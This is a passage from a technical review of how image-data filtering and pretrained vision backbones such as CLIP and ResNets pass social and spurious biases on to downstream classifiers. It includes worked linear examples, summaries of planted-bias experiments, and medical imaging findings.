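To compare women and men, the team ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and kept about 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. Girls passed the filter more often than boys, but women over 20 passed less often than men of the same age.

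Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because the filter removes more of what was already rare. The pattern did not hold for every group. When they sorted the faces by race using CLIP's own features, the filter dropped images of Asian people most often, then White, Latino and Black people. White people made up 66.8% of the faces, yet their images were dropped more often than those of Latino or Black people.

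The filter can also strengthen associations between gender and particular words. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women. Filtering can therefore add to spurious correlations even when women's overall representation doesn't change, for example by removing more of the women who appear alongside the word "career".

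These figures rely on software's guesses about gender and race, and they do not prove that CLIP responds to the group itself. Sites that show more pictures of one group could also just write better alt text. A developer who trains on the filtered data gets the same mix either way, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

### Filters for English

Many developers also keep only English captions. Pouget and colleagues measured the effect by training SigLIP models on three versions of Google's WebLI collection: English captions only, captions in all languages, and captions from all languages machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion image-caption pairs during training, and the team trained three models on each version to check whether the differences were due to chance.

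| Test (accuracy, %) | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Household objects, Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Guessing the country of a photograph, GeoDE | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects in homes with monthly incomes above $1,998, but only 29.9% in homes below $200. Training on the translated data reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. Overall accuracy also rose, so the gap did not shrink only because the model got worse on richer homes. However, the English-only model was more accurate on ImageNet, so a team that chose its data by that measure would pick the English-only version.

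The last row of the table matters most for people who use only the model's image encoder, because the test involves no text. It uses a linear probe trained on frozen features, with up to 25 pictures per country. The untranslated model did best on this test but barely improved on Dollar Street, where it had to match images with English class names. It had apparently learned useful visual features that did not align well with English words.

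Pouget and colleagues also partly avoided the trade-off by training on the translated data first, then switching to English data for roughly the last sixth of the time. This kept ImageNet accuracy at 70.3% and raised landmark accuracy to 45.9%, about two points above the English-only model.

Wang and colleagues followed this up in 2025 by comparing three sets of 5 billion pairs: a random sample of English pairs, a set chosen by CLIP, and a set chosen by a filter that the team trained on its own web data. The table shows results for models that had seen 30 billion examples.

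| Measure | Random English sample | CLIP filter | Team's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on standard Western tests (%) | 23.2 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| Average error on cultural diversity tests (%) | 49.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| Dollar Street accuracy, poorest homes (%) | 33.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Dollar Street accuracy, richest homes (%) | 65.7 | 62.2 | 67.3 |
| Distance from an even male–female split on random images (points) | 31.0 | 14.1 | 35.5 |

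The CLIP filter made the model slightly better on standard tests and clearly worse on cultural ones. Most of the cultural loss comes from three tests of guessing where a photograph was taken. The error rose by only one to two points on each test of recognising objects and landmarks. A classifier for local foods or buildings might need the features that help locate a photograph, but one for car parts probably would not.

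The CLIP filter narrowed the income gap from 32.7 points to 30.1, but only because accuracy fell more for the richest homes than for the poorest. The filter also seems to have halved the model's tendency to match random images with one gender. That tendency varied between 11 and 27 points at different stages of training, so its exact size is unreliable, but it was lower than the random sample's at every stage. A filter can therefore reduce a gender bias while damaging cultural coverage, and an audit that checked only one of these would be misleading.

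### Does training without labels avoid the problem?

Networks can also learn bias from images alone, without labels or captions. In *Image Representations Learned with Unsupervised Pre-training Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan examined two leading models trained without labels and found that both linked social groups with stereotyped attributes.

Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, extended the test to 11 models trained without labels and one trained with them. All 12 had the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet images, so they differed mainly in their training task. The researchers ran 39 association tests on each model and counted a bias when a result that strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

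The number of biases depended heavily on the training exercise. A model that learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated showed no biases in its final features. Contrastive models, which learn to give two altered copies of one picture similar features, showed between 8 and 12. Some contrastive models showed more biases than the label-trained model, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that contrastive training strengthens chance resemblances between pictures of a group and pictures of an attribute. However, a non-contrastive model that learned to predict how patches of a picture fit together also showed many biases.

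The raw counts are less convincing because networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, also showed many biases when the team tested them. When the team scrambled the pixels of the pictures of social groups or objects in 13 of those tests, 11 of the biases remained. Brightness probably explains part of this, since the "pleasant" pictures tended to be lighter, as did the pictures of people with light skin. The differences between models are therefore better evidence than the number of biases in any one model.

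Training on ImageNet without its labels does not remove their influence, because people found the pictures by searching for the category names. Asano and colleagues say that ImageNet's bias comes mainly from these searches and the choice of 1,000 categories. Their alternative, PASS, starts from 100 million Flickr photographs not selected by category. They removed every picture with a person in it and limited each photographer to 80 images, leaving about 1.4 million. Backbones trained on PASS did better than those trained on ImageNet or two similar collections in 8 of 13 tests with frozen features, and matched ImageNet at estimating human poses. Leaving people out therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. The pictures with a known location still come mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan, and the team warns against treating PASS as free of bias.

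Later image-only models learned from much larger collections. *Vision Models Are More Robust and Fair When Pretrained on Uncurated Images Without Supervision* (Priya Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained on Instagram photographs without labels to models trained on ImageNet with labels. The improvement it reports could therefore come from the more varied pictures as much as from the absence of labels. The same problem applies to DINOv3, which also learned from Instagram photographs.

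## Why can a bias survive retraining on data that does not contain it?

Salman, Jain and colleagues found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) that a backbone's biases often persist in a classifier built on it, even when the classifier is trained on images that do not contain them. Their explanation begins with a linear model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Weights that the new images never change

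Suppose a model estimates the probability that a picture shows a dog rather than a cat:

probability of dog = σ(w · x), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here x lists the picture's features, w holds one weight per feature, and σ turns any score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%. For each training picture, the weights change by

change in w = −η × (σ(w · x) − y) × x

where y is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and η is a small step size. The bracket is the model's error on that picture, a single number, so each change is a multiple of x. If a feature is zero in a picture, its weight stays put however wrong the prediction was.

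Suppose the model now has three features. Shape is +1 for a dog's outline and −1 for a cat's. Texture is +1 for a coat typical of dogs and −1 for one typical of cats. The marker is 1 if the picture has a yellow square in the corner and 0 otherwise. Many dog pictures in the pretraining data had the square, and pretraining produced weights of 0.5 for shape, 2 for texture and 3 for the marker. The team retrains the model on its own pictures, none of which has a square.

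One of them shows a cat with a dog-like coat, x = (−1, 1, 0). Its score is −0.5 + 2 + 0 = 1.5, so the model puts the probability of a dog at 82%. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become (0.91, 1.59, 3). The shape weight has risen and the texture weight has fallen, but the marker's weight has not changed. If many more pictures bring the weights to (2, 1, 3), the same cat scores −1, a 27% probability of a dog, and the model classifies it correctly. If a yellow square is then pasted into the corner, the score rises to 2, or 88%. The team would never discover this from its own test pictures, because they contain no square and the marker's weight therefore has no effect on accuracy.

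The same holds for any direction (any combination of features) perpendicular to all the new pictures. Small datasets leave many such directions. With 1,000 features and 300 pictures, there are at least 700 independent ones.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a version of this for training that runs until the weights settle:

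final weights = w* + the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the new data

where w* depends only on the new data. In the directions that the new pictures do cover, the starting weights therefore leave no trace. If the team's pictures had yellow squares on cats as often as on dogs, the confident mistakes on marked cats would push the marker's weight down, and it would end at the same value whether it started at 3 or at 30.

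Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, including the marker's. The effect is usually tiny. With the settings that Salman and colleagues used to retrain one of their cat-and-dog classifiers, this shrinkage totals less than 0.1% over the whole run.

### Why a frozen backbone is harder to correct

The model above starts the new task with its old weights. A linear probe trains a new head on a frozen backbone, so the bias it inherits is in the backbone's features.

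Take a backbone that combines shape and marker in a single feature, h = shape + 3 × marker.

| Picture | h |
|---|---|
| Cat | −1 |
| Dog | 1 |
| Cat with marker | 2 |
| Dog with marker | 4 |

A head trained on clean pictures learns that a higher h means a dog. If its score is simply h, it gives an ordinary cat a 27% chance of being a dog and a marked cat 88%, as before. Now suppose the team adds the square to half of its cats and half of its dogs. The head can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, which amounts to choosing a cut-off. A cut-off of 0 gets the marked cats wrong, and a cut-off of 3 gets the unmarked dogs wrong. No cut-off is right for all four kinds of picture, because whatever weight the head uses, the marker moves the score one and a half times as far as the difference between a cat and a dog does. Full fine-tuning can change the 3 inside the backbone, and the balanced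 pictures would push it towards zero.

Real backbones have hundreds of features, so the outcome depends on whether those features mix shape and marker in different proportions. If the backbone also had a feature equal to shape + marker, the head could multiply that feature by 3, subtract h, and get twice the shape with no marker. Training on balanced pictures favors this combination, but training on clean pictures does not, because the two features are identical when there is no marker. Balancing the data can therefore reduce a bias even when the backbone is frozen, and how much remains depends on how well the features separate the biasing cue from the real one.

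The size of the features matters as well. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite as

penalty = τ × Σ (v_j² / λ_j)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty, v_j is how heavily the head relies on direction j, and λ_j is how much the features vary in that direction. Relying on a direction with 25 times the variance costs one twenty-fifth as much. If pretraining made gender or background vary strongly in the features, those cues are cheap for every head built on them, and even a partial correlation in the new data may be enough for a head to pick them up.

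Full fine-tuning does not solve the problem by itself. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) extends the derivation to a linear backbone with a linear head. Each update to the backbone is again built from the training pictures, so the backbone's response to anything perpendicular to them stays the same. If no training picture has a yellow square, the backbone keeps responding to yellow squares. The paper studied accuracy on unfamiliar images rather than bias, but its experiments on deep networks fit this account, since fine-tuning changed the features of images like the training data more than those of unfamiliar images.

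The linear theory thus predicts that the bias can survive both full fine-tuning and training only a new head if the new data lacks the marker. It predicts that full fine-tuning can remove the bias if the new data balances the marker, though a new head may not. Deep networks are not linear, and retraining one on shapes can also disturb its response to the marker, so these predictions need testing.

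### Planting a bias and looking for it later

Salman and colleagues ran most of their tests on ResNet-18, a small network design from 2015. They pasted a yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which span 118 categories, without changing the labels. They pretrained one backbone on this altered ImageNet and another on the original, then adapted both to various other tasks using training images without squares. They then pasted the square onto test images and calculated the share of correctly classified images that became misclassified. The backbone trained on the original ImageNet was the control, since a square can also cause mistakes just by covering part of a picture.

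With a frozen backbone, the square caused more mistakes across the tasks if the backbone had seen it on dogs. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. That result depends partly on the network. In a repeat of the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, every other design tested resisted the square better than ResNet-18 did under full fine-tuning.

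Marking more of the dogs made the pretrained network more sensitive to the square, but the classifiers built on it showed no such trend. The strength of this bias in the backbone therefore poorly predicted its strength in those classifiers.

The team then added squares to the new training images at random, so the squares no longer predicted any class. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but some of it remained when the backbone was frozen. Both results match the linear theory.

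The next two experiments used things that occur naturally in photographs, since few real biases are as simple as a yellow square. In one, the team pretrained a network on COCO pictures to tell dogs from cats. People appeared in the dog pictures but not in the cat pictures. The team then retrained the network on 485 new pictures of each animal, none with people. In both modes, the classifier was still highly sensitive to whether a person was in the picture.

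The other experiment sorted CelebA faces into old and young. The skewed pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. The control backbone's pretraining set had 2,500 faces from each of these four groups. The team retrained both backbones on 10,000 other faces, half old and half young, in three versions: only women, 80% women, and equal numbers of women and men. In every version and in both modes, the classifier built on the skewed backbone was more sensitive to gender than the one built on the control.

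The version with equal numbers is a problem for the linear theory. Its faces vary in gender, and gender does not predict age among them, so full fine-tuning should have been able to correct the bias. Training may have stopped too early. The 20 listed passes through the data, at 1,024 faces per batch, amount to only about 200 updates. A deep network can also fit balanced training faces well and still use gender when it classifies new ones.

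The remaining experiment used unmodified ImageNet. A network trained on it leans towards "tennis ball" when a picture contains a yellow disc, and towards "chainlink fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has neither class, but laying the disc or the pattern over its test pictures shifted classifiers built on the ImageNet backbone heavily towards particular classes. Classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift. A pasted-on hat had a similar effect, and the fence pattern also skewed classifiers for birds, flowers, food and scenes.

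This comparison is looser than the others, because a pretrained network differs from one trained from scratch in many ways besides the bias. But it is the only one of these experiments in which nobody altered or selected the pretraining data to create the bias. *Mark My Words* (2023) describes a similar case. ImageNet networks associate watermarks in Chinese characters with the class "carton", and earlier research had found that the networks remain sensitive to such watermarks after fine-tuning.

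| Bias in the backbone | New training data | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Survives | Survives, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares at random | Partly survives | Removed |
| People appear with dogs | No people | Survives | Survives |
| Men old, women young | Women only | Survives | Survives |
| Men old, women young | Equal numbers of all four groups | Survives | Survives |
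| Yellow disc, chain pattern | Neither class present | Survives | Survives |

Balanced data removed the yellow-square bias, but only under full fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues did not try balancing the data for the people-with-dogs bias or for ImageNet's own cues.

### When the new data has the same skew

A team's own images often share the backbone's skew. Wang and Russakovsky studied this situation by fully fine-tuning ResNet-50 backbones. They made one backbone heavily gendered by training it only to tell men from women in CelebA. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes and measured the gap in false positive rates between women and men.

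For four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), the gendered backbone led to a larger gap than the most biased of the three controls. Comparing it with the most biased control is a strict test, so it may have missed some smaller effects.

A classifier was more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute it was learning was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, since gender then helps it fit its training images. It was also more likely to do so when the attribute was hard to learn compared with gender. To measure this, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on images where the attribute and gender always went together, then tested it on images where they did not, to see which of the two it had learned better. Glasses are easy to learn by this measure, and a slightly open mouth is hard.

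A regression on 22 observations, two for each attribute, estimated the effect of correlation at 2.19 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and the effect of faintness at 1.30 (0.27 to 2.34). Both effects are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain because the intervals are wide.

Classifiers trained on few images were also more likely to inherit bias. Wang and Russakovsky varied the number of images from 16 to about 130,000 to find when the gendered backbone and the control gave equally biased classifiers. This took about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are fainter and more strongly correlated with gender. Classifiers trained from scratch were fairer than those built on either backbone, but less accurate until the full dataset was available.

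Retraining on more images does not always reduce the bias. In a similar test on COCO, Wang and Russakovsky selected the half of the pictures in which the objects were most predictive of gender. Retraining on 10,000 of these instead of 1,000 widened the difference between the gendered backbone and its control. They suggest that the data was so skewed that gender remained useful for prediction. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which extra images with the same correlation do not cause the model to unlearn it.

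The effects of underrepresentation in pretraining data also carry over. Wang and Russakovsky built labels out of two types, such as "light hair" for blond or brown hair, and pretrained one backbone on each type alone. They fine-tuned both on the combined label, with the two types equally common, and compared how well the resulting classifiers handled one of the types. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the label above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 12 pairs of types, the classifier whose backbone had not learned the tested type in pretraining scored 0.124 lower after fine-tuning on 128 images and 0.036 lower after 1,024. Even the smaller gap was larger than chance would explain.

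Wang and Russakovsky ran a more realistic test on household objects from Dollar Street. They fine-tuned backbones on 128 images, only a tenth of them from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, whose pictures come largely from richer regions. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy on Dollar Street, while one pretrained on the geographically varied GeoDE collection reached 13.1%. Both scores are low, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on faces.

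### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Both papers find that classifiers can inherit a backbone's bias. Salman and colleagues stress that the bias can persist even after a team has balanced its data, while Wang and Russakovsky conclude that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct much of it.

Wang and Russakovsky think the likely reason is that Salman and colleagues froze most of the network. This fits the yellow square, which balanced data removed only under full fine-tuning, but not the CelebA faces, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. Too little data does not explain the CelebA result either, since 10,000 faces is more than twice the number at which Wang and Russakovsky's slowest case converged.

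The relation between the old task and the new one may matter more. Salman and colleagues pretrained and retrained on age, so the new classifier could reuse an age feature that already had gender mixed into it. Wang and Russakovsky's backbone had learned only gender, and a task such as spotting earrings needs different features. Wang and Russakovsky also tuned the learning rate and weight penalty on validation images. Salman and colleagues list only one set of training settings for CelebA, which may have left more of the old features in place.

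The papers also set different standards. Salman and colleagues counted a model as showing bias transfer if it was more sensitive than a clean control, while Wang and Russakovsky looked for a gap larger than the worst of three controls. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is tentative.

### What later work has tested

Both of these founding experiments on bias transfer in vision used convolutional networks that are now old. Many current backbones, including most of the DINOv3 family, are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches.

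Some later studies show that pretraining can remove biases as well as add them. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared ResNet-50 classifiers trained from scratch on Waterbirds with classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned on Waterbirds. The classifiers trained from scratch associated yellow with land birds, and a small yellow patch raised their confidence in that label by 12%. The pretrained classifiers had not learned this association, but a human face in the background raised their confidence in "land bird" by up to 4%. Faces had no significant effect on the classifiers trained from scratch.

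*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a clear benefit from pretraining in a task where fur colour was a misleading cue for telling dogs from cats. A network trained from scratch relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied more on the animal itself. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examined how much vision transformers rely on where things appear in a picture. ImageNet pretraining passed on some of this bias, but the fine-tuned models had slightly less of it overall than models trained from scratch.

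Cohen-Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, one of them CLIP, and found that pretraining helped the models handle unfamiliar kinds of image but hardly protected them from biases in the fine-tuning data. CLIP fine-tuned on CelebA to classify hair colour was little more robust than networks trained from scratch. The same CLIP backbone became both accurate and robust when fine-tuned instead on just 64 images, all of women, half of them copies edited to change the hair colour. In this case, the bias seems to have come mainly from CelebA rather than from CLIP.

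The choice of backbone made more difference in medical imaging. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks to detect lung masses in CT scans, adding a small tag to training scans that showed a mass. They then tested the networks with the tag on the healthy scans instead. When the tag was most strongly correlated with a mass in training, AUC on this reversed test was 0.02 for a backbone pretrained on ImageNet and 0.22 for one pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. When they used imperceptible smoothing instead of the tag, the AUCs were 0.01 and 0.60.

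The difference was smaller, about 0.12 on average, when the misleading cue was the patient's gender in chest X-rays. The two backbones performed about equally well on ordinary tests, so a hospital comparing only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. On the CT scans, networks with no pretraining did about as badly as those pretrained on ImageNet, so medical pretraining seems to have protected the classifiers, rather than ImageNet pretraining having harmed them.

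*Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (2024) adds causal evidence. Editing the fine detail in the pretraining images changed whether the fine-tuned networks learned a shortcut. The early layers' response to fine and coarse detail also stayed largely the same during fine-tuning.

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning barely changes the leading directions of a pretrained network's weight matrices, along which a layer amplifies its input most. These directions were more stable in models pretrained on more data. If biases lie along them, large modern backbones could be harder to correct than the ResNets were, but the study measured weights and did not test for bias.

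What a network keeps from pretraining also depends on the size of its initial weights in each layer, according to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026). The paper derives a trade-off between keeping what was learned in pretraining and learning new features, and its experiments on ResNets supported the theory. Two backbones trained on the same images could therefore pass on different amounts of bias if their initial weights differ in size.

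*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread across multiple layers of a vision model. This is another reason to doubt that retraining the head alone will always remove them. However, *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that adaptation makes pretraining bias largely irrelevant for CLIP backbones connected to a language model.

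## Do more biased backbones produce more biased classifiers?

The experiments with planted biases show that a backbone's bias can reach the classifiers built on it. A team choosing between two real backbones also needs to know whether the one that scores worse on a bias test will produce the more biased classifier. If so, the team could test each backbone once, which takes much less work than testing every product built on it. The evidence suggests that the answer depends largely on how much training comes between the backbone's features and the final prediction.

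### Zero-shot use

Zero-shot use involves no further training between a model's features and its output. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured how closely bias in the features matches bias in the output in this setting. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2, on retrieval, which means finding the texts that best match an image or the images that best match a text.

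One of their tests used 1,000 portraits of Black women from a set that included digital blends of real faces. For each portrait, they calculated an association score by comparing the image with 25 strongly positive and 25 strongly negative words. Girrbach and colleagues used the same kind of score for words and gender.

They then retrieved the 500 words, out of about 20,000, that best matched each portrait, and averaged human ratings of how positive those words were. To measure how well the first score predicted the second, they computed a rank correlation across the 1,000 portraits. They repeated this for five other combinations of race and gender, and for other pairings of input and output.

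| Input | Retrieved items | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Positive or negative words | 0.81 |
| Names of groups | Pleasant or unpleasant pictures | 0.78 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant pictures | Names of groups | 0.91 |
| Positive or negative words | Portraits | 0.78 |

The average over all 114 analyses was 0.83. That includes 42 baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words.

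The high correlations are partly a result of this design, because both scores come from the same similarities. A portrait that lies close to the 25 most negative words will usually lie close to many other negative words. The correlation was still weaker in some cases. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for the names of groups, it was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men.

Each correlation compares portraits, pictures or words within one model, so the study does not test whether the more biased of two models gives more biased results. In zero-shot use, the more biased model does so almost by definition, as long as the test uses the same kinds of pictures and words as the product. This condition is easy to break, and Birhane and colleagues warned that replacing one of their labels with a synonym could reverse their results.

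Training on the task can narrow the gap between groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on each task. The gaps below are differences in accuracy between two groups, in percentage points.

| Task | Groups | CLIP accuracy (%) | CLIP gap | Trained network accuracy (%) | Trained network gap |
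|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair, CelebA | Gender | 74.1 | 16.0 | 86.6 | 6.8 |
| Gender, UTKFace | Race | 96.7 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 2.3 |
| Ethnicity, FairFace | Gender | 57.4 | 0.3 | 66.8 | 0.9 |
| Visible face, Facet | Gender | 33.1 | 7.1 | 67.6 | 4.3 |
| Bird type, Waterbirds | Background | 78.1 | 7.0 | 85.6 | 2.9 |

CLIP's gap was larger on three of the five tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the trained network, because Tan and colleagues searched many training settings for a version that was accurate for both groups, while CLIP had only one written description per class. The two networks also differ in design.

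On a set of skin-lesion images, zero-shot CLIP and the trained network had the same gap between age groups, about 4 points of AUC. But CLIP's overall AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the trained network's was 0.88.

### Backbones connected to a language model

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues looked for a link between a backbone's bias and the bias of systems built on it. From 29 public CLIP models, they chose ten with similar overall accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and kept both frozen, training only a small two-layer network that converts image features into a form the language model can use. They trained all ten systems with the same data and settings, then had them answer questions about pictures and write captions.

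The team ranked the ten backbones by bias before and after this training, using several measures and several attributes, including gender and skin tone. The strongest of the 28 resulting correlations was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between a backbone's bias by ethnicity and the finished system's bias by skin tone. Most of the others were weak. Backbones that did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people did not reliably lead to systems with the same bias.

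Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. By a standard approximation, a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.6 more than half the time, and the 95% interval around the observed 0.61 runs from about −0.05 to 0.90. However, none of the 28 analyses found a strong link, and several should have if strong links were common.

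The backbones' bias ranking changed with the kind of pictures in the test, so noise in the measurements may have hidden some of the relationship between backbone bias and classifier bias. A correlation also cannot detect a bias that all ten backbones share. If every CLIP model associates the word "engineer" with men about equally strongly, all ten classifiers could inherit that association without producing any correlation.

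Ramos and colleagues attribute their weak correlations to convergence between the models' features. For each model, they calculated the similarity between every pair of pictures in a test set, then compared these similarities across models. Average agreement was 0.940 for the original backbones and 0.994 at the output of the trained connecting network. They argue that the frozen language model pulls the features towards the same arrangement, which makes pretraining bias "largely irrelevant to downstream bias".

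The figures support this less strongly than they appear to. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of positive numbers that vary little. Two unrelated lists with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would already score about 0.96. The rise to 0.994 could therefore mean that the connecting network makes all pictures look more alike, without arranging them the same way for every backbone. The rise also does not show that the models' handling of gender or skin tone converged.

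The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. The language model generates the answers and captions, so some of their bias probably comes from its training and is the same in all ten systems. A classifier with a linear probe has no shared language model, so its bias could depend more on the backbone.

### After fine-tuning

An earlier study, *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023), measured gender associations in five ResNets and one CLIP model before and after fine-tuning them to recognise objects in COCO and in the larger Open Images collection. One test checked whether a model's features place men closer to surfboards or cars and women closer to fashion accessories. A positive score means the features follow this stereotype. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning on Open Images.

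| Backbone | Surfboards, before | Surfboards, after | Cars, before | Cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k labels | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo (no labels) | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR (no labels) | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet labels | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

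The two backbones with the strongest associations at the start also had the strongest at the end. Across all six backbones, the rank correlation between starting and final scores was 0.77 for both surfboards and cars. That is higher than any correlation in the study of ten CLIP models, but with only six backbones it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

Fine-tuning also strengthened some associations. The link between men and cars grew in four of the six models, including the ordinary ResNet-50, where it was initially indistinguishable from chance.

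Ranjit and colleagues conclude that models pretrained with labels keep more of their bias than self-supervised ones, but their results are mixed. They also calculated the rank correlation between each model's associations of people with objects before and after fine-tuning. On COCO, the correlation was 0.82 for the self-supervised SimCLR model and 0.07 for the label-trained ResNet-18. All these scores describe features, and a classifier's predictions could change more or less.

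Across seven datasets, Tan and colleagues compared the predictions of classifiers that started from ImageNet weights with those of classifiers trained from scratch, using the same range of training settings for both. Pretraining generally raised overall accuracy, especially on small datasets such as Waterbirds, and also helped the worst-served groups, but it did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups.

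A team that avoided pretrained backbones would therefore usually lose accuracy without reliably gaining fairness. Wang and Russakovsky found that classifiers trained from scratch were fairer, but the pretrained backbones in their comparison had learned from CelebA, the same skewed collection of faces used for the new tasks. Neither result shows that all pretrained backbones are equally fair. Tan and colleagues compared training from scratch with only one pretraining source, ImageNet.

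### Medical imaging

In medical imaging, Juodelyte and colleagues found that a backbone pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images, resisted several planted shortcuts better than one pretrained on ImageNet. But when the shortcut was noise too faint to see, both backbones relied on it heavily in chest X-rays, while the RadImageNet backbone did better in CT scans. RadImageNet includes CT scans but no X-rays, so they suggest that its backbone never learned to ignore this kind of noise in X-rays.

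Results were similar with four network designs, so the protection from RadImageNet pretraining does not seem to depend on the architecture. The pretraining images probably account for it, since editing them removed the protection in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*.

These tests used only 248 to 500 images for training and validation. Wang and Russakovsky's experiments suggest that the backbone has the most influence when the new data is both scarce and skewed, as it was here.

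#### Chest X-rays with a frozen backbone

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared a proprietary chest X-ray backbone with a DenseNet-121, a standard network design. The backbone's developers provided its features but not its weights, so users could not fine-tune it. The DenseNet-121 was fully fine-tuned on X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from a US hospital.

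The team first looked at the three directions along which each model's features varied most. These directions mainly reflected disease. The team then tested whether men and women, or patients of different races, were distributed differently along them. The differences were statistically significant in 10 of 12 comparisons for the frozen backbone and 4 of 12 for the DenseNet.

Next they trained three heads of increasing size on the frozen features. They set each model's threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%, and scored each group by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Depending on the head, the score for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below the model's average across groups for detecting fluid around the lungs, and the score for women was 6.8% to 7.8% below average for the label "no finding". A larger head did not close the gaps. The DenseNet's gaps were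 substantially smaller.

The backbone with more bias in its features thus produced more biased classifiers, but the two models differ in too many other ways to show that the bias in the features was the cause. The frozen backbone was trained on about 800,000 X-rays, more than 700,000 of them from India, while the DenseNet had all its weights adapted to the hospital used in the test. Glocker and colleagues think freezing may explain part of the difference.

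Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested many more backbones, all frozen. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 chest X-ray findings on each of nine public backbones, making 117 classifiers, and compared patients of different races within two hospitals. No classifier had a significant race difference in AUC at either hospital. False positive rates were another matter:

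| | Classifiers with a significant race difference | Median difference per 100 X-rays without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 107 of 117 | 12 |
| The other hospital | 54 of 117 | 6 |

The two measures can disagree because AUC depends only on how well a model ranks images within a group. If a model scores every image in one group slightly higher, that group's AUC stays the same, but more of its patients without the finding score above the shared threshold.

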